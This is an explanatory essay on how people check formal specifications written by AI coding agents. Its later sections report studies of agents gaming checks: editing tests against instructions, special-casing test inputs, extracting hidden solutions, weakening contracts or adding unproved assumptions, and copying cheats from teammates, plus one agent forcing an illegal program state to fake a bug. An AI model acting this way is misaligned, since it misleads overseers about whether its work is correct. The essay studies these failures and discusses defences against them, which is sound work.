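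Cheng and colleagues report that Specula found 136 bugs, with no false alarms, in the 14 systems they checked with the latest version. It reproduced all of them, although two had no serious visible effect. Of the model violations that reached the reproduction stage, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% were false alarms caused by mistakes in the model or the invariants. The final reports were reliable because the agents had to demonstrate each bug in the running program.

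This safeguard depends on the agent following its instructions. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs, and 39 false reports reached the reproduction stage. The agent correctly rejected 33 of them. For the other six, it broke its instructions by forcing the running program into an illegal state to make the bug appear. Cheng and colleagues did not see this happen with Opus 4.8.

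### What people can oversee without reading the model

It hardly matters that nobody reads the model when the goal is to find bugs. The developers of libgomp, a library that helps programs use several processors at once, asked for help checking a proposed change. Specula ran for about six hours and found two bugs, one of which had been in the existing code for at least five years. People confirmed both in an hour and a half. They could judge the failures directly, so a flawed model would mainly have wasted computing time.

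A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The program might be correct, or the model might leave out the step where the program goes wrong, as a model of the Enactors could have. Recorded runs reveal such an omission only if the program takes that step during recording. TLC also often searches only to a limited depth. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can differ from the code in ways they didn't catch, and that the invariants may not cover everything a system should guarantee.

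The agents also decide what counts as correct. For etcd's replication library, they wrote an invariant that a majority of servers must have a record on disk before the system treats it as committed. For MongoDB, they required only that the record be in memory, which is the design that lost the bank's withdrawal. This was reasonable, because MongoDB's history showed that its developers had deliberately offered this faster, less durable option. But an agent that infers what people want from what the code does can mistake a bug for a deliberate choice. Across all 48 systems, the agents cited the code or its comments as evidence for 87% of the invariants, and documentation or other literature for only 20%.

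People could take over this decision without reading the whole model. Someone at the bank doesn't need to know TLA+ to decide whether a confirmed withdrawal is allowed to disappear when two servers crash. The bank could approve a list of such invariants, along with the failures the software must survive, and let the agents write the actions and test them against recorded runs.

The bank would then have to stop the agents from changing the list on their own. Specula's agents revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems, usually because the first version was wrong. If the specification were locked, the agents would have to send each of those revisions to a person, with their evidence and the sequence of steps that broke the original invariant.

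## Whether people can check a specification

A list of invariants approved by the bank's managers protects customers only if the managers notice when an invariant is wrong. Engineers have overlooked such mistakes in software for metros and aircraft, but individual cases don't show how often this happens. Researchers have measured how often people miss mistakes by giving them specifications that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong.

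### Rules about behaviour over time

Engineers often write rules about the order or timing of events in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic (STL), which is common in robotics, also has time limits. Suppose a robot must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent:

```
G[0,30] (distance_to_opponent > 1)     true at every step from 0 to 30
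F[0,30] (at_goal)                      true at some step from 0 to 30
```

If an engineer leaves out the first line, the robot may still reach the goal safely or may run into the opponent, so anyone checking the rules has to consider every route they allow.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 adults could check specifications. Each of the 30 cases showed a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and the STL rules for one team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

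Participants usually approved safe rules correctly, but they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to look for a losing one. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Some cases presented the rules in indented English or as a decision tree instead of a formula. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. The English was a symbol-by-symbol translation, so a well-written summary might work better.

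The game was new to everyone, and even experts in formal methods rarely practise this kind of checking. But the rules were at most a paragraph long, which Siu told MIT News was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to make people check more actively. Two groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a set of rules before approving it, or one losing route that obeyed the rules before rejecting it. For one group, software confirmed that the routes obeyed the rules. The two groups were right 66% and 67% of the time, compared with 62% for a group that drew nothing, and the differences were not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50%, because there were only two possible answers this time. Drawing the routes roughly doubled the time people spent.

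Finding three winning routes doesn't show that the rules exclude a losing one. In the group without software feedback, participants who wrongly approved unsafe rules were more likely to have drawn valid routes than those who rejected them. Those who approved unsafe rules understood them well enough to follow them but missed what else they allowed. One participant took a more promising approach and imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

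### Misreading single formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people who had already studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language without STL's time limits. When participants translated short formulas into English, 23% of the answers from a class of 57 students and 15% of those from 29 researchers were wrong. When they translated English into formulas, the error rates were 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

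Many students misread `until`. The formula `blocked until reviewed` requires a review to happen eventually, so a bank can't leave a card blocked forever without reviewing it. Half of the class missed this requirement in formulas of the same form, as did nine of 11 students in a later round. People also read formulas as if they began with `always` when they didn't. The formula `blocked => next(refused)` applies only to the first moment, and it needs `always` in front to cover later ones.

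In a later study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found mistakes even among experts.

If agents write the formulas, people only have to read them, which is easier than writing them. But the more formulas a specification has, the more likely a reader is to misread at least one. Someone who misreads 15% of formulas, with each mistake independent of the others, has about a 20% chance of reading a ten-formula specification correctly (0.85<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.20).

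### Judging assertions about code

Programmers are more likely to encounter postconditions than temporal logic. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition when the program runs. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion correctly described its function.

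The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about four out of five in both cases. They spent 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do better.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The programmers saw one of two assertions, paraphrased here:

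```
A   Every number in the result is in both lists,
    and the result is sorted without repeats.

B   The result equals the sorted list of all numbers in the first list,
    repeats included, that are in the second list
    and occur exactly once in the result.
```

Assertion B rejects some correct results. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return 1. But the first list contains 1 twice, so B compares the result with 1, 1 and reports an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw B recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw A recognised that it was correct.

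Plain-English comments didn't help overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Comments that left something out were worse than exact ones. Programmers who read the incomplete comments were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, although they felt more confident. PDD Kit's reviewers face a similar risk if the plain-language intent leaves out part of the formal contract.

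People may be better at checking specifications for their own software, because they know what they want. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't make the remaining ones easier to find.

Asking people whether a specification looks good can't replace a test of accuracy. In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), a tool that writes specifications, 17 graduate students rated its output about as highly as the reference specifications. Kaufman and Murali's participants were satisfied with their judgements, but their confidence was not significantly related to whether they were right.

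### What teams do with specifications

Participants in these experiments had to read what the researchers gave them, but at work people may not read a specification at all. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. They also analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories.

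Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most of the 13 interviewees who hadn't built a tool read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read them in full typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and technical leads reviewed specifications together.

In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specifications. These figures suggest that few people take part in writing or reviewing specifications, but they don't measure how carefully anyone read them. A colleague might have discussed a specification in a meeting or read it without commenting. Inline comments also appear only when a specification goes through a pull request, which some projects skip.

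The single-author figure also depends on how projects store their files. About 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit (a saved set of changes), and a file with one commit almost always has one author. OpenSpec moves a specification to a new folder when the work is finished, and the histories Agarwal and colleagues retrieved omit commits made before that move. OpenSpec and Spec Kit account for 89% of the files, so the results are weak evidence about other tools or private company software.

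The specifications also contained material that most reviewers don't need. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 of the documents and estimated that 77.6% of specifications included implementation detail, meaning how to build the software. The instructions for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit are to leave this out. Interviewees added it because agents did poorly on complex tasks or lacked information about the company's internal systems. Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail named classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

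This makes it harder for a manager to find the decisions that matter. If the bank's specification explains which database table stores the daily total, the manager may stop reading before the line that sets a limit for each account instead of each customer. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show the intended behaviour first. They also recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished software must meet), even if agents produce the rest.

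Some interviewees benefited from reading a draft even when it wasn't quite right, because it showed them what they hadn't decided. One asked "is that what I want?" while reading each specification. The experiments on comprehension measured only whether people could spot errors, so they didn't capture this benefit.

### Asking people easier questions

People may find it easier to judge one concrete example than a general rule. Microsoft's TiCoder uses this idea. It has a language model generate several candidate programs and tests, then looks for inputs for which the programs give different outputs. The developer sees one of these inputs with a proposed output and answers yes, no or undefined. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

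Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder might ask the developer whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the answer is no, TiCoder drops the programs that keep repeats. The developer has settled an ambiguity in the request without reading a formula or a program.

In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort when using it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped develop the tool.

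Examples helped in this study but not in the one by Hurley and colleagues. A likely reason is that TiCoder chose examples that distinguished between interpretations, whereas Hurley's participants had to think of their own. But TiCoder can find such examples only where its candidate programs differ. If every candidate omits the bank's daily limit, they will all allow a withdrawal of 600, and TiCoder will not show that case to the user.

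*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar approach to rules about time. A person labels sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable and answers questions in ordinary language, and an algorithm works out the formula. The method has not yet been tested with human users.

Animation can also help, as it did for the engineers who found a mistake in their proved USB model. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples of behaviour that satisfies a formula and plots or animates them. Its developers used it to write rules for dangerous traffic situations and reported that it helped them revise their formulas, even though they had backgrounds in logic. They had no comparison group. An animation shows only the cases someone runs. The bank, for example, would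 discover the problem with its daily limit if someone tried withdrawing 500 from each of two accounts belonging to the same customer.

A prover can cover all cases at once by deriving consequences from the specification, as the AWS engineers did for their authorization program. Without reading the whole specification, a person can decide whether such a consequence should hold. For example, the bank's manager might ask for a proof that no customer can withdraw more than 500 in a day. The proof would fail because the agent's contract sets the limit for each account, and a model checker could produce the example with two accounts. This method finds the mistake only if somebody thinks to ask about the limit per customer.

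Engineers can also use the verifier to test the specification rather than the program, by writing deliberately wrong programs and checking that the verifier rejects them. The bank might try one program that charges a hidden fee, one that takes money from another customer and one that lets a customer exceed the limit by using a second account. The verifier would accept the third program, showing that the contract was too weak.

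### Measuring soundness and completeness

Lahiri defines two measures of a specification's quality that a computer can calculate before anyone writes the program. A specification is sound if it accepts every right output, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. (The soundness of a verifier is a separate matter.)

In practice, engineers can check only a limited number of outputs, so they alter the known right outputs of tests to make wrong ones. Completeness is the fraction of these altered outputs that the specification rejects. It needn't reach 100% when a task has several right answers, because an altered output may also be right.

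The function for shared numbers has only one right answer for each pair of lists. Here are two tests, each with three wrong results:

| First list | Second list | Right result | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | empty; 2; 2, 3, 4 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 1 | empty; 1, 1; 1, 2 |

Assertions A and B from the experiment can serve as specifications. A third version, C, requires the result to contain exactly the numbers that are in both lists, sorted and without repeats.

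| Specification | Right results accepted | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |

A is sound on these tests but only 50% complete. It forbids numbers that aren't shared, but it doesn't require the result to include all the shared ones, so it always accepts an empty list. Kaufman and Murali still counted A as correct because they defined correctness as soundness alone. B is neither sound nor complete.

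Experts can miss the same flaw. Lahiri describes a specification for this task, written by GPT-4, that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". An automated completeness check found that the specification accepted the empty list, and changing "only if" to "if and only if" fixed the flaw. The reviewers had also missed two other mislabelled specifications and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies, which the automated checks found.

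The scores depend on the tests. B would look sound if tested on only the first pair of lists, because neither list contains a repeat. The completeness score depends on whether the wrong outputs resemble mistakes that programmers and agents make. If the wrong outputs for a withdrawal contained errors only in the customer's own balance, a contract could score 100% for completeness even if it let the program take money from someone else's account.

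These measures also need someone to supply the right outputs. The examples a developer accepts in TiCoder could be used as right outputs, and the ones the developer rejects as wrong outputs. People would then judge individual results, and the computer would compare those results with the formula.

### How well models draft specifications

Better drafts would leave people with fewer mistakes to find. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs in Java projects, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. Models can also write invariants that cover a whole module. One good invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, so people have much less to read.

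VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming problems, tests whether a model can turn a description into a formal specification in Lean. Each problem has a reference specification, and the model's version must be sound and complete relative to it on a set of test cases. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on VERINA and on 300 harder problems of their own, and trained a model for the task, AuXSpec-27B. The table gives the percentage of specifications that passed on the first attempt.

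| Model | VERINA, description only | VERINA, with test cases | 300 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 86.2% | 57.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.2% | 77.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 85.1% | 29.8% |
| AuXSpec-27B | 84.5% | 91.9% | 65.7% |

Adding test cases to the prompt doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A few approved examples can therefore help an agent write a specification, as well as helping a person check it.

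Wang and colleagues needed a quick way to score AuXSpec-27B's attempts during training. A formula in Lean may refer to infinitely many numbers, so a computer can't always evaluate it directly. The researchers therefore had models write each postcondition in two forms, one that defines the right output and one that a computer can run on test cases. They could then automatically reward attempts that gave the right results.

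The two forms might disagree on inputs the tests don't cover, so Wang and colleagues tried to prove them equivalent in all 3,037 problems of their dataset. The attempts exposed errors in 31 specifications that had passed every test and a review by language models. But an equivalence proof can't reveal a misunderstanding that both forms share. One of the researchers read the 300 benchmark problems and found errors in 21, including nine misunderstandings of this kind.

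Researchers also read 100 specifications that their trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They confirmed that 90 were correct and found errors in the other ten. The specifications were for programming exercises with fairly complete descriptions, and a request from a bank manager would leave out more.

A rough calculation combines this result with the experiment on programmers. Suppose ten of 100 specifications are still wrong after the automatic checks, and readers do as well as Kaufman and Murali's participants. They would approve about 67 of the 90 correct specifications and five of the ten wrong ones. The share of wrong specifications among those approved would fall only from 10% to 7%, and readers would send back about 23 correct ones. The two studies used different kinds of specification, so these figures are only an illustration.

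All ten errors concerned which inputs the program should treat as valid. Reviewers with little time could start by asking the agent for examples of inputs that are valid and invalid under its specification. At the bank, these might include a withdrawal of exactly 500 and a second withdrawal from the same customer's other account.

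## How an agent can meet a specification and miss its purpose

Some weak specifications will get past both human reviewers and automatic checks. This often does little harm when a person writes the code, because a programmer asked for a sorting function knows what sorting is and supplies whatever the specification leaves out. Coding agents usually know this too, but they revise their code until a check passes, and the easiest program that passes may not be the one people wanted. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an agent satisfies a specification or check as written but misses its purpose.

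An agent can meet a specification and miss its purpose without trying to deceive anyone. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose score depends on how much dust it collects. The robot may dump dirt on the floor and sweep it up again because that raises its score.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a contract for sorting whole numbers requires only that the result be in order:

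```
sort(input) returns output
  ensures  for all positions i < j in output:  output[i] <= output[j]
```

A program that always returns an empty list meets this contract. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so no pair is out of order and the proof succeeds. The obvious repairs rule out the empty list but let in other wrong programs, as the results for the input 3, 1, 1 show:

| What the contract requires | A program that meets it | Result for 3, 1, 1 |
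|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Returns nothing | empty |
| Ordered, same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ordered, same length, only numbers from the input | Repeats the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| Ordered, same length, every number from the input and no others | Drops repeats, then fills up with the largest number | 1, 3, 3 |
| Ordered, each number as often as in the input | Sorts the list | 1, 1, 3 |

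The last version needs only one line more than the original contract:

```
  ensures  for every number x:  count(x, output) = count(x, input)
```

Now only one result is acceptable. The smallest number must come first, repeated as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

The agent can still choose how to produce that result. For a list of a million numbers, comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while an efficient method takes about 20 million, and both meet the contract. The contract also doesn't limit how much memory the function uses or forbid it from sending a copy of the list somewhere.

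If the function sorts records instead of numbers, even the result is no longer fixed. A bank might sort transactions by date and require each one to appear exactly once. Three transactions on the same day can then appear in six orders, and some of those orders might make a customer's statement show an overdraft that never happened. Much of this freedom is useful because it lets agents improve code without new approval, but it causes trouble when people care about something the contract leaves open.

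### Four routes and their defences

An agent can end up with an accepted but useless sorting function in four ways, and each needs a different defence.

| Route | What the agent does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a weak specification | Returns an empty list because the contract requires only order | Look for wrong programs that the contract accepts |
| Weakening the specification | Deletes the line about counts when the proof fails | Lock the specification and send changes to a person |
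| Satisfying the check instead | Returns the expected answers for the test inputs and nothing useful for others | Hide some tests, or prove the property for every input |
| Adding an unproved assumption | Tells the verifier to assume that the output is in order | Reject such assumptions, or list them for approval |

Locking the specification doesn't stop an agent from exploiting its weaknesses, because the agent doesn't need to change it. Somebody has to find the weaknesses first. Krentsel and colleagues recommend adversarial reviewers, who search for programs that meet the requirements but defeat their purpose. Another agent could do much of this searching and show a person the programs it finds, since a person can see at once that an empty list is wrong.

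An agent can weaken a specification in less obvious ways than deleting a line. When writing a sorting function, it could add a precondition that the input is already in order, then return the input unchanged. Every postcondition would hold, but anyone who used the function would have to sort the list first. Mathematical proofs can be weakened in the same way. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes how researchers compared a written OpenAI proof about fluid motion with its version in Lean and found that one Lean statement needed a stronger assumption, so it established a weaker result. This can happen without anyone intending it. A lock on the specification therefore has to cover preconditions and definitions as well as postconditions.

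Agents satisfy the check instead of the specification mainly when the check is a set of tests. With proofs, the corresponding risk is an added assumption, as in the project behind *The Prover Is the Judge*.

### A database that stored nothing

One agent's task was to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. It made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But the benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, and the agent's program recalculated them whenever the benchmark read them, without ever storing the values that users supplied. Krentsel and colleagues credit the case to *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

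Krentsel and colleagues see two gaps here. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that a store must keep the values its users give it, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought of it. The model gap is the difference between the conditions people assume when they check a program and the conditions it will meet in use. The benchmark used predictable values, while real users save whatever they like. Better test data would have exposed the trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

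A formal contract could have blocked the trick by stating the requirement for every possible value:

```
put(key, value)  ensures  store[key] = value
                 ensures  for every other key k:  store[k] = old(store[k])

get(key)         ensures  result = store[key]
```

No rule can predict an arbitrary `value`, so the proof fails for a program that throws the data away. Whoever writes the contract must also decide what `get` should return, which makes the original omission harder to overlook. But the contract doesn't cover crashes, so an agent could still gain speed by keeping all the data in memory, where a power cut would erase it.

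Realistic test conditions alone don't prevent gaming. Krentsel and colleagues describe a second optimiser, which had to balance work among the specialised parts of an AI model. It improved its score by sending some parts no work. The test conditions needed no correction, but the objective didn't require every part to be used.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents satisfy a check at the expense of the task, using tasks that an honest agent can't pass. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs from large software projects. The researchers either changed the expected answer in one test or added a test that contradicted an existing one. In one problem, the description implied an answer of 2, but the altered test expected 3.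 The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with a changed answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that handled the tested cases specially.

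Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code that treated the test cases specially. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the matching SWE-bench tasks.

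Zhong and colleagues found that agents also cheated less when they could end a task by flagging it for a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. These results give some support to GitHub Next's design for PDD Kit, which returns contradictions to the team instead of leaving the agent to settle them.

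Catching the cheating afterwards was less reliable. Language models that reviewed the agents' work detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the changes were more complicated.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested newer models on some of the LiveCodeBench problems with a changed answer. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even GPT-5 rarely cheated on this kind of problem, so the results don't show how newer models would behave on large projects.

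Other tests suggest that the problem has not gone away. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, so hiding the answers helps only if the agent can't reach them. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete. Its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and the highest counted cheating as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR as saying that it considered none of the estimates robust.

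Stronger checks may change how agents behave, as well as how much cheating goes undetected. In experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro, *Why do models task game* found that the model's beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability affected whether it cheated.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team often read one another's code, and Vaid tested whether cheating spreads this way. The study ran 20,111 agents, most of them GPT-5.6 Luna, in 17 experiments with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent worked on a problem with one faulty test and was told not to write code for particular test inputs. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

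When all the earlier work in the record was honest, 4% of agents cheated, but 94% did after they saw an accepted cheat. Even a description of the check could be enough to prompt cheating. With no earlier work to read, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to two. But in another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning after a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record.

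In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the other agents. But the cheating didn't always continue. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

The setup made cheating unusually attractive, because every correct program failed the faulty test and only cheats could earn the "accepted" label. In most of the experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Claude models aren't always safer, though. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

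Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, tested conditions closer to everyday work by planting an approved test hack in a code repository and running Claude Code there 200 times. No run copied the hack, but none removed it. Mawer's explanation is that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code. The result could also be due to the choice of model, since the only Anthropic model in Vaid's study didn't cheat either.

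Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A team that discovers a gamed contract would also have to decide what to do with the code that passed it. Removing that code from places where other agents can read it might help, but Vaid did not test this.

### Verified programs with little to prove

What GitHub Next calls "vibe verification" produces vacuous proofs, which a verifier accepts even though they rule out almost no wrong behaviour. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose contract requires only that the result not be negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the function can return 0 and still pass.

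Vempaty and colleagues asked what it means when a verifier accepts most of a model's programs. They reproduced a method by Li and colleagues in which a model writes a program in Dafny and, once the verifier accepts it, a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks, including HumanEval's 164 short problems. The researchers then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition, and whether any postcondition referred to a property defined in a separate specification.

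| Benchmark | Attempts the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to a separately defined property |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The check in the last column is syntactic. It looks only for the name of a separately defined property, so the 98% of HumanEval proofs that failed it are not necessarily worthless. For example, a function that doubles a number could have the postcondition "the result equals 2 × x", which determines the result completely but fails the check because it doesn't use such a name. A named property that is always true would pass. Even without a postcondition, Dafny proves some things, such as that the program eventually finishes.

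About 93% of all attempts also passed HumanEval's basic tests, but if a program had no postcondition, its proof was no evidence that its output was correct.

The prompt probably caused much of the gap. It included an example from Li and colleagues of a function with no postcondition, followed by some expected outputs. Dafny assumes those outputs during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 mostly produced programs with the same structure. Vempaty and colleagues call this explanation plausible, but they did not try a different prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the model would write postconditions if asked.

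In a system called VCG, one agent writes a specification, others write the code and the proof, and the system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on a set of basic problems in Rust, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on harder problems from VeriContest, a competitive-programming benchmark. A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation into Rust or in the tests.

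Of the 1,316 programs on VeriContest that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which examine the precondition and test whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs. Many of the rest probably worked but had faulty contracts. If an agent later broke one of these programs, the proof might still succeed.

No person approved the specifications in the experiment, so it shows what can happen when agents supply both the specification and the code. It doesn't show that the agents chose weak specifications in order to pass.

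### Whether formal specifications reduce gaming or move it

The best argument that formal specifications reduce gaming is that a proof covers every input, so an agent gains nothing by recognising the test cases. Krentsel and colleagues say a sound proof closes a third gap, the evaluation gap, in which a check passes a program that breaks the written requirements. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how this worked for lean-zip, a compression program. Agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and after each change Lean had to confirm that compressing and then decompressing any data would return the original. The result compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, though other programs were faster.

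The agent that sped up the key-value store could not have used its trick here, because a program that throws data away can't restore it. But a program that leaves the data unchanged also satisfies this property. The developers therefore need to measure size and speed separately, and agents can game those measurements.

This seems to have happened with GenDB-V, a Cornell project in which agents built database engines and a verifier checked them. The researchers reported that programs built for individual types of query ran 22 to 61 times as fast as two existing databases, DuckDB and Umbra. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026) uses an analysis by Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, to explain why those figures are misleading. On Neumann's machine, Umbra answers the benchmark's 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds, and moving the required data through memory takes about 280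 milliseconds by itself. An engine that read the same data could therefore be at most about twice as fast.

Most of the reported gain came from preparing a special data structure for each query while loading the data. Some of the code also relied on the way the benchmark numbers its rows. The engine would return correct answers for any database, but this shortcut made it fast only on data numbered the same way. Foma proposes freezing the finished program and then measuring it on work that was not used to develop it.

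Lean-zip and GenDB-V fit the same explanation. The proofs guaranteed the properties people had stated, and the agents looked for speed in whatever the proofs didn't cover. Shifting the gaming to unproven properties can still be an improvement, since a database that is slow on unfamiliar data does less harm than one that loses data. But at the bank, the unproven property might be each customer's daily limit, and the proof could then make matters worse by giving people a reason to stop checking.

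Neither project had a control group. A better experiment would give the same agents the same requests and randomly assign each request either visible tests or an approved formal contract. People would spend as much time writing the tests as the contracts. Vempaty and colleagues add that a fair comparison needs equal information, attempts and opportunities for repair, and a full account of failed attempts. Reviewers who didn't know which check an agent had faced would then compare each accepted program with the original request.

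Their results show why random assignment matters. On HumanEval, programs with a postcondition passed the tests 80% of the time, compared with 94% for those without one. The postconditions may not have caused any of this gap, because the model may have written them more often for harder problems.

The experiment would also have to count correct programs that the checks failed to accept, because a strict check can let through fewer wrong programs just by letting through fewer programs overall. The 124 wrong programs from VCG were 11.5% of those it fully verified but only 6% of its 2,080 attempts, since nearly half the attempts never produced a fully verified program.

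If agents with contracts delivered as many correct programs as agents without them, and fewer wrong ones, formal specifications would have reduced gaming. If they delivered just as many wrong programs, but with weak contracts and added assumptions instead of code written to fit the tests, only the method of gaming would have changed. The experiment should also include some requests that contradict their contracts, much as the tests in ImpossibleBench contradict the specifications, to find out whether agents stop and ask or prove that their code meets a contract that conflicts with the request.

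## What a proof written by an agent assumes

Suppose the bank has a strong withdrawal contract that its agent can't change, and the agent delivers a proof that the code meets it. Nobody will read the proof, which may be hundreds of thousands of lines long, but the bank can still rely on it because a separate program checks it. That check depends on several assumptions, though, and the proof means little if any of them is false. Engineers call everything that has to be right the "trusted base".

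### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

Here is a short proof in Lean that a deposit can't make a balance negative:

```
theorem deposit_safe (b x : Int)
    (hb : 0 ≤ b) (hx : 0 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ b + x :=
  Int.add_nonneg hb hx
```

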